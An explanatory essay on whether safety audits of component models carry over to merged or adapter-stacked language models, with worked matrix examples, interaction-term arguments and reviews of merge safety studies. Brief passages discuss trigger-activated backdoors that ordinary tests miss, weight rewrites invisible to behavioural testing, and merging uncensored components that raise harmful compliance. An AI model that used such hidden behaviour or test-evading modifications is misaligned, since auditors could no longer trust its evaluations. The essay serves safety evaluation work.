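# Whether audits of component models can certify a merged or adapter-stacked model

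## What are merged and adapter-stacked models, and what does an audit of one part establish?

A language model predicts the next fragment of a text by passing a numerical version of the text through a series of matrices. The many numbers in these matrices are the model's weights, and training sets their values. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower material, such as medical questions or refusals of dangerous requests. A weight update is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it.

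Developers can also make a new model from existing ones without further training, either by averaging the weights of several models or by adding several separately trained updates to one base model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the practice to work from 2018, including a method that averaged successive snapshots of a single training run. Free toolkits such as MergeKit have since let people with little expertise in the algorithms combine models. Some of the component models have passed a safety audit. Whether that audit applies to the combined model depends on how the two operations change the weights and on what the auditors claimed.

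### Averaging weights

Suppose that k models share one architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in all the others. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, write the merged model as

$$\theta_m = a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + \dots + a_k\theta_k$$

where each θ is the full set of weights of one component model and each a is its coefficient. In a weighted average the coefficients add up to one. Take two models that consist of a single 2-by-2 matrix each, and give both a coefficient of 0.5:

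$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the two components return (2, 4) and (6, 0), and the merged matrix returns their average, (4, 2). With a second layer, averaging the weights no longer averages the outputs. If one model multiplies its input by 1 twice and another multiplies by 3 twice, they return 1 and 9 for an input of 1, an average of 5. The model with averaged weights multiplies by 2 twice and returns 4.

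When all the components descend from one base model θ₀, the average has a second reading:

$$\theta_m = \theta_0 + a_1(\theta_1-\theta_0) + \dots + a_k(\theta_k-\theta_0)$$

Each component's update enters the merge at a fraction of the strength it had when audited, so the audit result for one part may not hold for the merged model. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), merged models made by simple averaging that included an expert trained for safety refused at most 25% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test set.

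Common descent also explains why averaging works. A network's internal units can swap places without changing what the network computes, so two networks trained from scratch will usually hold the same feature in different positions, and averaging them mixes unrelated features. Song and Zheng point out that models fine-tuned from the same starting weights keep their units in matching positions.

### Stacking adapters

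An adapter, or LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), is a weight update in compressed form. The developer freezes the base matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the shape of W₀. For a base matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in the matrix that they modify. A stack of n adapters gives

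$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_1 + \dots + \Delta W_n, \qquad \Delta W_i = s_i B_i A_i$$

with s a scaling factor for each adapter. In a 2-by-2 case with two adapters of rank 1, both scaled by 0.5:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

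The adapters' scaling factors don't have to add up to one, so two adapters can both act at full strength on the same matrix, whereas averaging would weaken each of them. The user can keep the adapters as separate files and switch them on and off, or add them to the base matrix and save the sum as an ordinary set of weights.

An adapter produces behaviour only in combination with a base model, so an auditor who tests one is testing W₀ + ΔW₁ at a particular strength setting. In *CLEAR* (2026), for example, a gate scores each prompt for risk and scales a safety adapter's contribution by that score, so the adapter acts strongly on dangerous requests and barely at all on harmless ones. A user who copies the adapter into another stack without the gate is running a different system.

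### The merge recipe

A merge recipe specifies the exact components, method and coefficients, so that anyone could recompute the combined weights. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes its candidates in this much detail. One is the uniform average of three snapshots, which the developers list by training step. Others weight later snapshots more heavily, using a stated decay value. The developers compared all of these with the single unmerged snapshot they would otherwise have released.

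Small differences in a merge recipe can change how the model behaves. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) blended two large models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, which writes out its reasoning between special tags before it answers, and V3-0324, which does not. General reasoning scores tended to rise smoothly with R1's share, but the tags depended on a threshold. Blends with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced them and blends with a smaller share generally did not, so "half of each" would be too vague a description of the model.

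### Who merges

Laboratories merge models before release and can test the result. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example, a model with 688 billion weights. The company made its base model by averaging the last six pre-training snapshots, with larger coefficients for the later ones. It then fine-tuned the base model to follow instructions and behave safely, and finally red-teamed the result (tested it with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers).

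Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the report on a business-oriented model of the same name, describes a more ambitious use of merging. Cohere merged expert models from six teams, covering code, safety, document retrieval, mathematics, multilingual work and long texts, at two stages of training. Staff set the merging coefficients by hand through trial and error. They found that raising one expert's coefficient usually helped in its own field, but the damage in other fields was much harder to predict. Cohere trained the model further after the second merge, partly to repair faults that merging had introduced, and ran its published safety evaluation on the finished model rather than relying on the safety expert's scores. The company also notes that evaluation takes far more resources than merging, which is a serious problem for organisations that have fewer.

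Downstream users often combine published parts that usually nobody has tested together. TNG Technology Consulting, a German firm, built the blends of R1 and V3-0324 and released one as R1T Chimera in April 2025. It combines R1's routed experts (blocks of the network that switch on selectively for each piece of text) with the rest of V3-0324. Klagges and colleagues report that by late May the model was processing close to 5 billion tokens, or word fragments, a day on one hosting platform. The team checked its blends primarily on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, neither of which is a safety test. For limitations and risks, the model card, TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025), refers users to guidelines that Microsoft wrote for MAI-DS-R1, a different model based on DeepSeek's work. A three-parent successor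 followed in July, and TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) describes it as "generally well-behaved".

There are also far more possible combinations than anyone could test. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four base models. Twelve models allow 4,083 different combinations of two or more, not counting different choices of coefficient. The study sampled 15 combinations at each intermediate size.

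### An audit finding as a claim with six slots

A usable audit finding states that an exact artifact, in a specific configuration, has a specific property on specified inputs, to a stated threshold and with a stated confidence. "This model is safe" is too vague to transfer to any other model. The red-teaming of A.X K2 provides most of these details. In the table below, the threshold is illustrative and the confidence interval is calculated from the published rate.

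| Slot | Red-teaming of A.X K2 | After someone merges A.X K2 with another model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact artifact | The fine-tuned A.X K2 weights | Different weights |
| Configuration | Non-thinking mode (short answers without written reasoning) | Uncertain, since the switch between modes may work differently |
| Property | Harmful compliance rate, with GPT-5 as judge under a fixed rubric | The same definition can stay |
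| Inputs | 224 Korean adversarial prompts, 78% of them conversations of several turns | The same prompts can serve, though new abilities may call for more |
| Threshold | At most 20% | The same threshold can stay |
| Confidence | Measured rate 12.1%; 95% interval of about 8% to 17% | None until someone has new evidence |

The model passes by some margin. The interval assumes that the 224 prompts are a random sample of the attacks that matter. That assumption is generous, because the prompts were written by the company's own annotators and participants in an in-house event.

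Changing only the configuration can reverse the audit's result. With the same prompts and the same weights, SK Telecom measured a harmful compliance rate of 33.9% in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before it answers. Cohere offers business customers "contextual" and "strict" safety modes, each selected by an instruction placed before the conversation, and tests the model separately without any such instruction. A pass in strict mode is no evidence of how the model behaves without the instruction.

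The threshold and the required confidence should be set before the results come in. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging in a model that returns decisions in a single pass, does this well. It counts a merge as working only if the merged model keeps at least 80% of the specialist's gains at the lower end of the confidence interval, and if the whole interval for the change in general accuracy lies above −2 points. *Altair-Nidhogg* also warns that its numbers are optimistic wherever the best setting was chosen and scored on the same items. The same problem affects anyone who tries many coefficients and reports only the best result.

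A.X K2 is its maker's finished product, and it becomes a component model when someone merges it. That person can reuse the property, inputs and threshold from the old audit, which saves the hard work of writing a good test, but the measurement applies only to the old weights.

An auditor can reach a verdict on a combined model in three ways, which discussions of merging often conflate. The first is verdict transfer, which means concluding that the combination passes because every component passed. The second is to calculate, from the components' weights, a limit on how far the combination can differ from models an auditor has already examined. The third is to test the combination directly. Verdict transfer requires no work beyond the component audits, so it needs the strongest justification.

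### Kinds of property

The properties an audit can claim vary greatly in strength. An average-rate property is how often something happens over a range of inputs, such as accuracy or the harmful compliance rate, and testing a sample of inputs is enough to estimate it. A worst-case property is that something never happens for any input in a stated set. A single counterexample refutes this kind of claim, but passing a thousand tests doesn't prove it if other inputs in the set remain untested.

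A merged model can match the average score of an expert model it was built from and still fail on questions that the expert got right. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The merged model may have lost 20 of the expert's correct answers and gained 20 others. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) measures this as "consistency", the share of an expert's correct answers that the merged model also gets right, which is 75% in this example. Similarly, in a safety audit, a merged model could have the same refusal rate as the audited part but carry out some dangerous requests that the part refused.

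A limit on capability is a claim that a model cannot do something even when a skilled person tries hard to make it, for instance by further fine-tuning. Refusals are not evidence of such a limit, because a model may refuse a task it can perform. Merging can also affect conduct and capability differently. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), blending a tuned model back towards its base lowered scores on a toxicity test but left hazardous knowledge roughly unchanged.

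Showing that a model has no hidden behaviour is harder still. Someone may have trained in a backdoor, a response that appears only after a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The auditor does not know the trigger, and random testing is very unlikely to find it. An ordinary test set therefore provides little evidence that even a single unmerged model has no backdoor.

### Meanings of "certify"

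The word "certify" covers several kinds of assurance, and a guarantee of one kind often passes for another.

In the strictest sense, certifying a model means proving deductively that every input in a defined set leads to an acceptable output, given stated assumptions about the model and the machine that runs it. Such a proof can establish a worst-case property.

A statistical bound is weaker, and it is what Kim and colleagues mean by "certifiable". They fix the component models and learn only the merging coefficients from a small set of examples. Learning so few numbers leaves little room for overfitting, so they can put an upper limit on the merged model's error rate that holds with a chosen confidence, in some cases from as few as 100 examples. The limit is loose: with 100 examples and 95% confidence, the simpler of their two main formulas adds at least 20 percentage points to the measured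 error. It also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the examples, which will not hold for an attacker's inputs. The artifact that the guarantee formally covers is a procedure that draws fresh coefficients at random for every prediction, not one fixed set of merged weights.

Other authors use a guarantee of bounded deviation, which ties the new model to ones that somebody has already examined. Song and Zheng give a standard example for the equal average of two models:

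$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{avg}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Here 𝓛 is the loss, the average prediction error that training tries to reduce, and L is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the weights move. For the two matrices in the averaging example above, the squared distance is 24, so the merged model's loss can exceed the mean of the components' losses by at most 3L. The formula is useful only with a trustworthy value for L. Because it limits an average, it still allows large changes on a few inputs.

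Finally, a product is certified in the everyday sense when a regulator, standards body or customer accepts it under a set of rules. Acceptance may rest on a proof, test results or documents about how the developer works. The rules determine which of these is enough for a model built from assessed parts.

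## If every part is safe, does it follow that the merged model is safe?

It does not follow. Two component models can each pass an audit and still combine into a model that fails the same audit, even if neither contains a backdoor and both audits were done correctly. One counterexample is enough to show that passing results for the components don't guarantee a passing result for the merged model, and counterexamples are easy to construct. Finding which step of the inference fails is harder, and that step determines what further evidence could repair the inference.

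### The argument against verdict transfer

Take a base model with weights W₀ and two weight updates, d₁ and d₂, which may be adapters or the results of ordinary fine-tuning. Choose one input, and let f(W) be a number that an auditor calculates from the output of the model with weights W, such as a risk score. The argument has four premises:

1. The component audits measure f at W₀ + d₁ and at W₀ + d₂, and perhaps also at W₀.
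2. The user runs a fourth set of weights, W₀ + d₁ + d₂. Its score is the base score plus each component's own effect plus an interaction term.
3. The measured scores leave the interaction term undetermined.
4. The interaction term can be large enough to push the score past the audit's threshold.

If all four hold, two passes are compatible with either verdict on the combination.

The interaction term is whatever remains after adding up the effects that each component has alone:

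$$I = f(W_0+d_1+d_2) - f(W_0+d_1) - f(W_0+d_2) + f(W_0)$$

Suppose the base model scores 1, the first component alone raises the score to 3, and the second alone raises it to 2. Adding the two effects to the base score gives a predicted score of 4 for the combination. If the combination actually scores 9, the interaction term is 5.

The third premise has a short proof. Adding the two updates, d₁ and d₂, to the base weights W₀ at strengths s and t gives the weights W₀ + s·d₁ + t·d₂. The base is then (0, 0), the two audited models are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the combination is (1, 1). If a function f fits the test results, f + c·s·t fits them equally well, because s·t is zero whenever one of the updates is absent. The two functions differ by c at the combination, and c can be any number. Testing each component at other strengths doesn't help, because s·t is still zero. Testing more inputs doesn't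 help either, because each input has its own value of c.

The same formula covers averaging if we multiply d₁ and d₂ by their merging coefficients, a₁ and a₂. Because averaging weakens each update, the component audits usually don't measure even the individual effects at the strength used in the merged model.

### Two worked examples

In the first example, a model has two weights, u and v. Its risk score is f = u·v, and a score of 1 or more counts as unsafe. The base model is (0, 0) and the two components are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Weights in successive layers multiply in this way, as in the two-layer averaging example above.

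The second example uses a linear model, in which the effects of weight changes on the output add up. The auditor measures the margin, which is how far the safe answer is ahead of the unsafe one. The base model has a margin of 10, each update lowers the margin by 6, and the model fails if the margin is zero or less.

| Weights | Risk score u·v (fails at 1 or more) | Linear margin (fails at 0 or less) |
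|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0, passes | 10, passes |
| First component | 0, passes | 4, passes |
| Second component | 0, passes | 4, passes |
| Average of the components | 1, fails | 4, passes |
| Base plus both updates | 4, fails | −2, fails |

In the product example, both components look harmless at every strength, since (2, 0), (20, 0) and (200, 0) all score zero. The risk comes entirely from the interaction term, which is 4 when the updates are added. Averaging halves both updates and cuts this term to 1, which still reaches the threshold. With coefficients of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the merged model would be (0.8, 0.8) and would pass with a score of 0.64.

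The linear model has no interaction term, but the sum still fails because each update uses 6 of a shared safety margin of 10. The average passes because each update then uses only 3. When a linear model has to clear a single margin, any weighted average of passing components also passes, because its margin is the weighted average of their positive margins. So averaging, unlike summing, can fail only where there is some nonlinearity.

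The nonlinearity can also enter after the model has computed its scores. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with whichever opening word scores highest. One component gives "Sorry" 10 points, "No" 0 and "Sure" 6. The other gives "Sorry" 0, "No" 10 and "Sure" 6, so both refuse. Even if merging averages their scores exactly, the result is 5, 5 and 6, and the merged model begins with "Sure". The guarantee for linear averaging fails here because one component refuses by scoring "Sorry" above "Sure" and the other by scoring "No" above "Sure".

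Both examples suggest a repair. If m₀ is the base model's margin on an input and m₁ and m₂ are the components' margins, the sum has the margin

$$m = m_1 + m_2 - m_0 + I$$

where I is now the interaction term of the margin. An auditor who knows all three margins, and who can show that I is never below −ε, can conclude that the combination passes wherever m₁ + m₂ − m₀ is greater than ε. In the linear example this gives 4 + 4 − 10 = −2, which correctly predicts the failure. A certificate that records only "pass" has thrown away the margins that the calculation needs, and no test of the components alone can supply ε.

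### Interactions in real networks

A defender of verdict transfer could accept both examples and reply that interaction terms in trained networks are too small to matter. The way networks are built gives little reason to expect this. Consider an input x that passes through two matrices, U and then V, and two components that each change both matrices. Multiplying everything out leaves the interaction term

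$$I = (\Delta V_1\,\Delta U_2 + \Delta V_2\,\Delta U_1)\,x$$

In each product, the input goes through one component's change in the first layer and the other component's change in the second. Testing a component alone doesn't cover either path.

Some merge recipes create the same kind of term inside a single layer. Instead of adding finished adapter updates, a user might add the B matrices together and the A matrices together, and only then multiply. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) writes out the result:

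$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + (B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

For the two small adapters in the stacking example above, leaving out the scaling factors, the bracketed cross terms are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Neither adapter contains this matrix. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* reports that merging the factors separately typically lowered performance by more than 10% on average, compared with multiplying them first and then merging the products. Multiplying first removes the cross terms within a layer, but not those between layers.

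For a general network and small updates, the interaction term is approximately d₁ᵀHd₂. The Hessian matrix H records, for each pair of weights, how much changing one alters the effect of changing the other. Tests of d₁ alone depend on how the weight changes in d₁ interact with each other, but do not measure how they interact with those in d₂. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies the same expansion to pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero, and warns that two weights with small individual scores may have a large joint effect. The interaction can be large even when only a few weights change, so using a small adapter does not prevent it.

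*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) defines a property called weight disentanglement. Each update has its own set of task inputs, such as photographs of cars or of handwritten digits. A model has the property if, on the inputs for one task, the combined model behaves exactly as if that task's update were the only one present. On those inputs the interaction term is zero and the other updates have no effect of their own, which is a stronger condition than in the linear example. It would justify applying the audit verdict on each update to the merged model for that update's task, provided that the auditor tested the update at the strength used in the merge.

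The experiments used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. For pairs of tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how often the combined model's prediction differed from the single-task model's. Disagreement was low near the base weights and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. When they added the updates for eight tasks to one CLIP model, average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4%, but that was only 76.5% of what the separate single-task models achieved.

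They then trained a version that was linear in its weights, which makes the interaction term in its outputs zero. It retained 85.4% of single-task accuracy, which is better but still well short of all of it. The remaining loss can come only from the other updates' own effects or from applying each update at less than full strength. Both also occur in the simple linear example.

Weight disentanglement has another problem as a basis for safety audits, because its definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. Someone who combines a safety adapter with a medical adapter cares most about dangerous medical questions, which belong to both tasks. The definition doesn't specify how the combined model should behave on them.

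Even where the tasks are separate, the conditions for disentanglement are demanding. Using a linear approximation of the network, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that two tasks are disentangled only if the second task's update leaves the output unchanged on every input of the first. This would hold if the two tasks relied on entirely separate internal features, but Liu and colleagues concede that such separation is rare in practice because different tasks often use the same features.

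Some evidence favours the defender. *SyMerge* (2024) assumes cross-task linearity, which means that an averaged model's output is approximately the average of its components' outputs, and reports that this held robustly in its experiments. If it held exactly, the merged model's average loss could not exceed the mean of the components' losses under the usual loss functions. Because it holds only approximately, the merged model could still fail on inputs where the margin is thin. The "Sorry" and "No" example also shows that a refusal can disappear even when outputs average perfectly.

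Large interactions also occur in practice. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), naively merging four audited adapters cut the score on a coding test from 62.8% to 44.5%. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that merging could bring back traces of written-out reasoning.

Passing every component does not guarantee that the merged model is safe, but component passes can still be useful evidence. *Audit Before You Merge* found that including one defective adapter in a four-adapter merge roughly doubled the drop in score on a mathematics test, from 10.5 to 21.7 percentage points. Screening the adapters clearly helped, though the clean ones still interfered with each other.

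### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the most explicit formal statement of the problem, though for AI agents rather than model weights. It describes an agent by the set of capabilities it holds, such as searching a database or sending a message. Under the paper's rules, holding certain capabilities together unlocks others. The closure of a set is every capability an agent can reach from it by applying these rules repeatedly, and a set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

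The theorem is that the union of two safe sets need not be safe. Its proof is a counterexample with three elements, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. An agent that holds only u₁ or only u₂ can reach nothing further, but one that holds both can reach f. For instance, if u₁ is reading customer records and u₂ is sending messages outside the company, f could be leaking the records.

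The counterexample depends on a rule with two preconditions. If every rule had only one, one of the two agents could already reach anything the union could reach, and combining safe sets would always be safe. The product example has the same structure, because when u and v can only be 0 or 1, their product is 1 exactly when both are 1.

A second paper, Spera's *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), restates the theorem in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from a database using rules. The program contains one rule, "p₁ and p₂ imply q", where q is the forbidden fact. Neither a database containing only p₁ nor one containing only p₂ yields q, but their union does. The translation makes existing Datalog algorithms usable in the framework, for example to update a safety check after a small change without starting again. Spera's further claim that any system with such joint rules will behave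 this way is too strong, because a joint rule that unlocks only harmless capabilities cannot make a union unsafe.

Spera is open about the theorem's modest mathematical content, writing that the failure of safe sets to combine is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians know it from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless-looking privileges. The paper claims novelty for applying the idea to AI agents and for the methods that it builds on top. (Spera declares a provisional patent on those methods.)

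Joint preconditions seem to be common in agents' work. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks. An automated rule identified many of these cases, and the figure counts dependencies, not harmful outcomes.

The theorem applies only loosely to merged models. A union keeps everything either agent could do, so in Spera's framework adding a capability can destroy safety but never restore it. With merged weights, however, adding a safety adapter can make a model refuse requests it previously carried out, and averaging can dilute a dangerous component until it has little effect. Spera's result is a good guide to systems in which several models or tools work side by side, but it is only an analogy for merged weights, where the case against verdict transfer rests on the interaction term.

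One feature of the framework does carry over. Anyone who knows the agents' actual capabilities and all the rules can easily compute the closure of the union, in time proportional to the size of the rule set. Two "safe" verdicts are not enough for this computation because they don't specify which capabilities each agent has.

### Verdicts and artifacts

A serious defense of component audits can start from the fact that the component weights and the merge recipe completely determine the merged weights, and therefore the interaction term for every input. The third premise of the argument describes what the auditors' test results leave open. It does not imply that anything about the merged model is random or unknowable. Anyone who knows that the components are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and that the risk score is u·v, can calculate the score of their average without testing anything.

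The reply is correct. The argument shows that an auditor can't infer the merged model's safety from the verdicts on its parts, but it doesn't rule out deriving a guarantee from the weight files and the recipe for combining them. The remaining question is how much an auditor has to know about the parts.

Detailed test results are enough for a linear model, because the auditor can add up the margins, but for real networks even perfect knowledge of how each part behaves is insufficient. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with MergeLock, a method for preventing others from merging a published model. MergeLock changes the attention layers, where the network multiplies two sets of numbers called queries and keys. The developer multiplies the query weights by an invertible matrix and applies the inverse to the key weights, so the two changes cancel and the model's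 output stays the same for every input.

An example with single-number weights shows why merging then fails. Suppose a model has a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3, with a product of 6. Changing them to 20 and 0.3 leaves the product at 6, so no behavioural test could tell the two versions apart before a merge. Averaging the original version with a second model whose weights are 2 and 3 gives (2, 3) and a product of 6. Averaging the rewritten version with the same second model gives (11, 1.65) and a product of 18.15.

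Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on image classifiers. They merged a classifier for aerial and satellite images with seven other classifiers, one at a time, and the merged models averaged 87.6% accuracy. After they rewrote the first classifier with MergeLock, the average fell to 3.5%, although that classifier on its own worked exactly as before. The experiment shows that merged models can behave completely differently even when their components behave identically on their own. It includes no case of harmless components producing a harmful model.

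The same freedom can also improve merges. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes an algorithm that produced better-performing merges by searching among equivalent versions of each model for the ones that fit together best.

Adapters have a similar freedom. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that infinitely many pairs of B and A have the same product. The choice of pair is "invisible while an adapter serves alone". It also doesn't matter if the user adds the finished products, but it affects the result when a recipe combines the factors of different adapters, as in the cross terms above. Doubling B₁ and halving A₁ would leave the first adapter unchanged but alter both cross terms. An auditor therefore needs the actual factor files as well as the recipe.

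Inspecting the weights can reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. In one of the classifiers that Wang and colleagues examined, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the query and key matrices an average distance of 0.3 from the base model, and MergeLock increased this to 270.3. A simple comparison with the base model would have revealed the problem. This supports the defender's reply, since the weights contained information that no behavioural test could provide.

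Turning such information into a guarantee is much harder than spotting an anomaly. The auditor needs an upper limit on the interaction term that holds for every input the audit covers, and plausible measurements of the weights may not provide one. One natural measurement to try is the overlap between the directions in which two updates move the weights. *PermDoRA* (2026) tested whether merging adapters in a way that respects their directions would reduce interference. It found only small, inconsistent differences and concludes that overlap is probably not the main cause of interference.

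Liu and colleagues had more success when they encouraged a right-angled structure within each update during fine-tuning, which improved several merging methods. The two results are compatible because changing how a component is trained is a stronger intervention than changing how finished components are combined. Liu and colleagues treat right angles between a model's weight vectors as a sign that its features are separate, but warn that the angles shouldn't be taken as the direct cause of disentanglement. Finding such angles gives an auditor a useful clue about the merge, but doesn't establish a limit on how badly it could behave. Bounds based on the distance between weights are meant to provide that limit, and tighter bounds are more useful.

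The reply also shifts the work to someone who has every part at the time of the merge. The auditor of one component usually doesn't have the other components and doesn't know which recipe a later user will choose. The interaction term depends on all of these, so nobody can calculate or bound it from one component alone. Whoever has all the parts must do this, and must do it again for each new recipe. If that person computes the merged weights and runs the model, they are testing the whole directly, without relying on the component audits.

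## How have merges of safe models behaved when tested?

Researchers have tested many merged models for safety, but most of the results have little bearing on whether audit verdicts on the components carry over to the merge. A useful study tests the merge and every component on the same prompts and uses the same classifier to label harmful answers. The choice of components also matters. Some studies include an already unsafe component, others combine safe components with no harmful intent, and a few use components designed to fail together. Later papers have sometimes cited a result about unsafe components as if it were about safe ones.

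### Merges with an unsafe component

The usual historical reference is *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024), which found that popular merging methods pass on a component's misalignment along with its expertise. The paper measured safety by having Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, classify answers to a fixed set of prompts. At least one component was already misaligned, so an audit of the components could have found the problem before the merge.

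Later descriptions of this result vary in accuracy. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, correctly say it shows that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, are vaguer, writing that merging skill models into an aligned model degraded its safety without mentioning that any component was misaligned. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AlignMerge*, wrongly cite Hammoud and colleagues for the claim that merges can be highly misaligned "even when each component model is individually safe", although their next sentence refers to "a single misaligned expert". They repeat the claim later in the section. A reader who trusted this account would take the 2024 paper as evidence against verdict transfer, when it shows only that an unsafe component can make a merge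 unsafe.

More recently, Ma and colleagues measured how much an unsafe component raises a merged model's compliance with harmful requests. They took updates from "uncensored" models, which are versions of a base model with the refusals removed, and added them to the base at coefficients from 0.2 to 1. They then gave each merged model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20% of requests before the merge, 26% at a coefficient of 0.2 and 46% at 0.6, and its highest rate was 61%. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 17% before the merge and 31% at 0.6, and its highest rate was 54%.

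The damage therefore depends on how much of the unsafe component the merge contains. Another uncensored version of Qwen complied with 63% of the requests on its own, and its merge with the base at a coefficient of 0.6 complied with 47%. That is close to the 46% expected if compliance rose from the base's 20% in proportion to the coefficient (20 + 0.6 × (63 − 20)). An auditor who allowed up to 30% would fail the uncensored component but could still pass a merge that contained a small enough share of it. Auditors should also measure components instead of relying on their descriptions. The maker of a third donor model had edited it to remove refusals, but it complied with only 21% of the requests, about the same as the unedited model.

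A safe component can also offset an unsafe one, so a merge doesn't necessarily fail because one of its components does. *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) reports a harmfulness rate of 44.2% for a task adapter alone. Combining it with a safety adapter gave rates of 44.0%, 40.0%, 32.9% and 2.0%, depending on how the two were weighted.

### Safe components merged without harmful intent

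The cleanest evidence that audit results carry over from components to merges is a control measurement in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, August 2026). They fine-tuned each of six chat models separately on five ordinary datasets, covering general instructions, code and school mathematics. They first tested the fine-tuned models on AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, and then merged them in pairs, giving ten merges for each base model. For both sizes of Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion weights), neither the components nor the merges complied with any of the requests.

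The merges from the other four base models had average rates of 1% to 4%, and their components were also near zero. An average of 4% across ten merges could mean that every merge scored 4%, or that one scored 40% and the rest scored zero. The fine-tuning was light, with a single pass through each dataset, and it left the models' refusals largely intact. The result therefore applies to merges of mildly modified versions of a well-behaved model, which are probably common, but it is weaker evidence about merges of heavily modified models.

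In other experiments, harmless additions had mixed effects. Ma and colleagues added a mathematics skill to three base models and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. The rate fell to as low as 9% on Qwen and 7% on Llama. On Mistral-7B, it started at 48% and rose at every coefficient tested. An adapter trained on general instructions raised Qwen's rate from 20% to 28%, while a coding adapter left it close to the original level, at 24%.

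These experiments add a single update to a base model, as do sweeps between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, such as the one in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. At a coefficient of 1, the merged model is just the fine-tuned component, so a rise in harmful compliance there is the component's own effect, and a component audit would catch it. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) points out that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, so the auditor can't skip a component because its training data seem harmless.

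A merge that scored worse than both the base and the finished component would be a stronger counterexample to verdict transfer. The Mistral results hint at one. On a subset of 50 requests, the base complied with 50%, the mathematics model with 58%, and the merge at a coefficient of 0.6 with 64%. With a limit of 60%, the base and the mathematics model would pass and the merge would fail. But the merge complied with only three more requests than the mathematics model, so chance could easily explain the difference.

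Choudhary and colleagues provide more informative data because they tested two components and four merges on the same tasks. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two in equal proportions using four common methods: plain averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. SLERP interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES discards the smallest fine-tuning changes and resolves conflicts where the two models changed a weight in opposite directions. DARE-TIES deletes some changes at random and enlarges the rest before applying TIES.

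The refusing model was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on 9,000, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 9,000 examples for each. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Grading accuracy, full data | Refusal rate, full data | Grading accuracy, matched data | Refusal rate, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading component | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusing component | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
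| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

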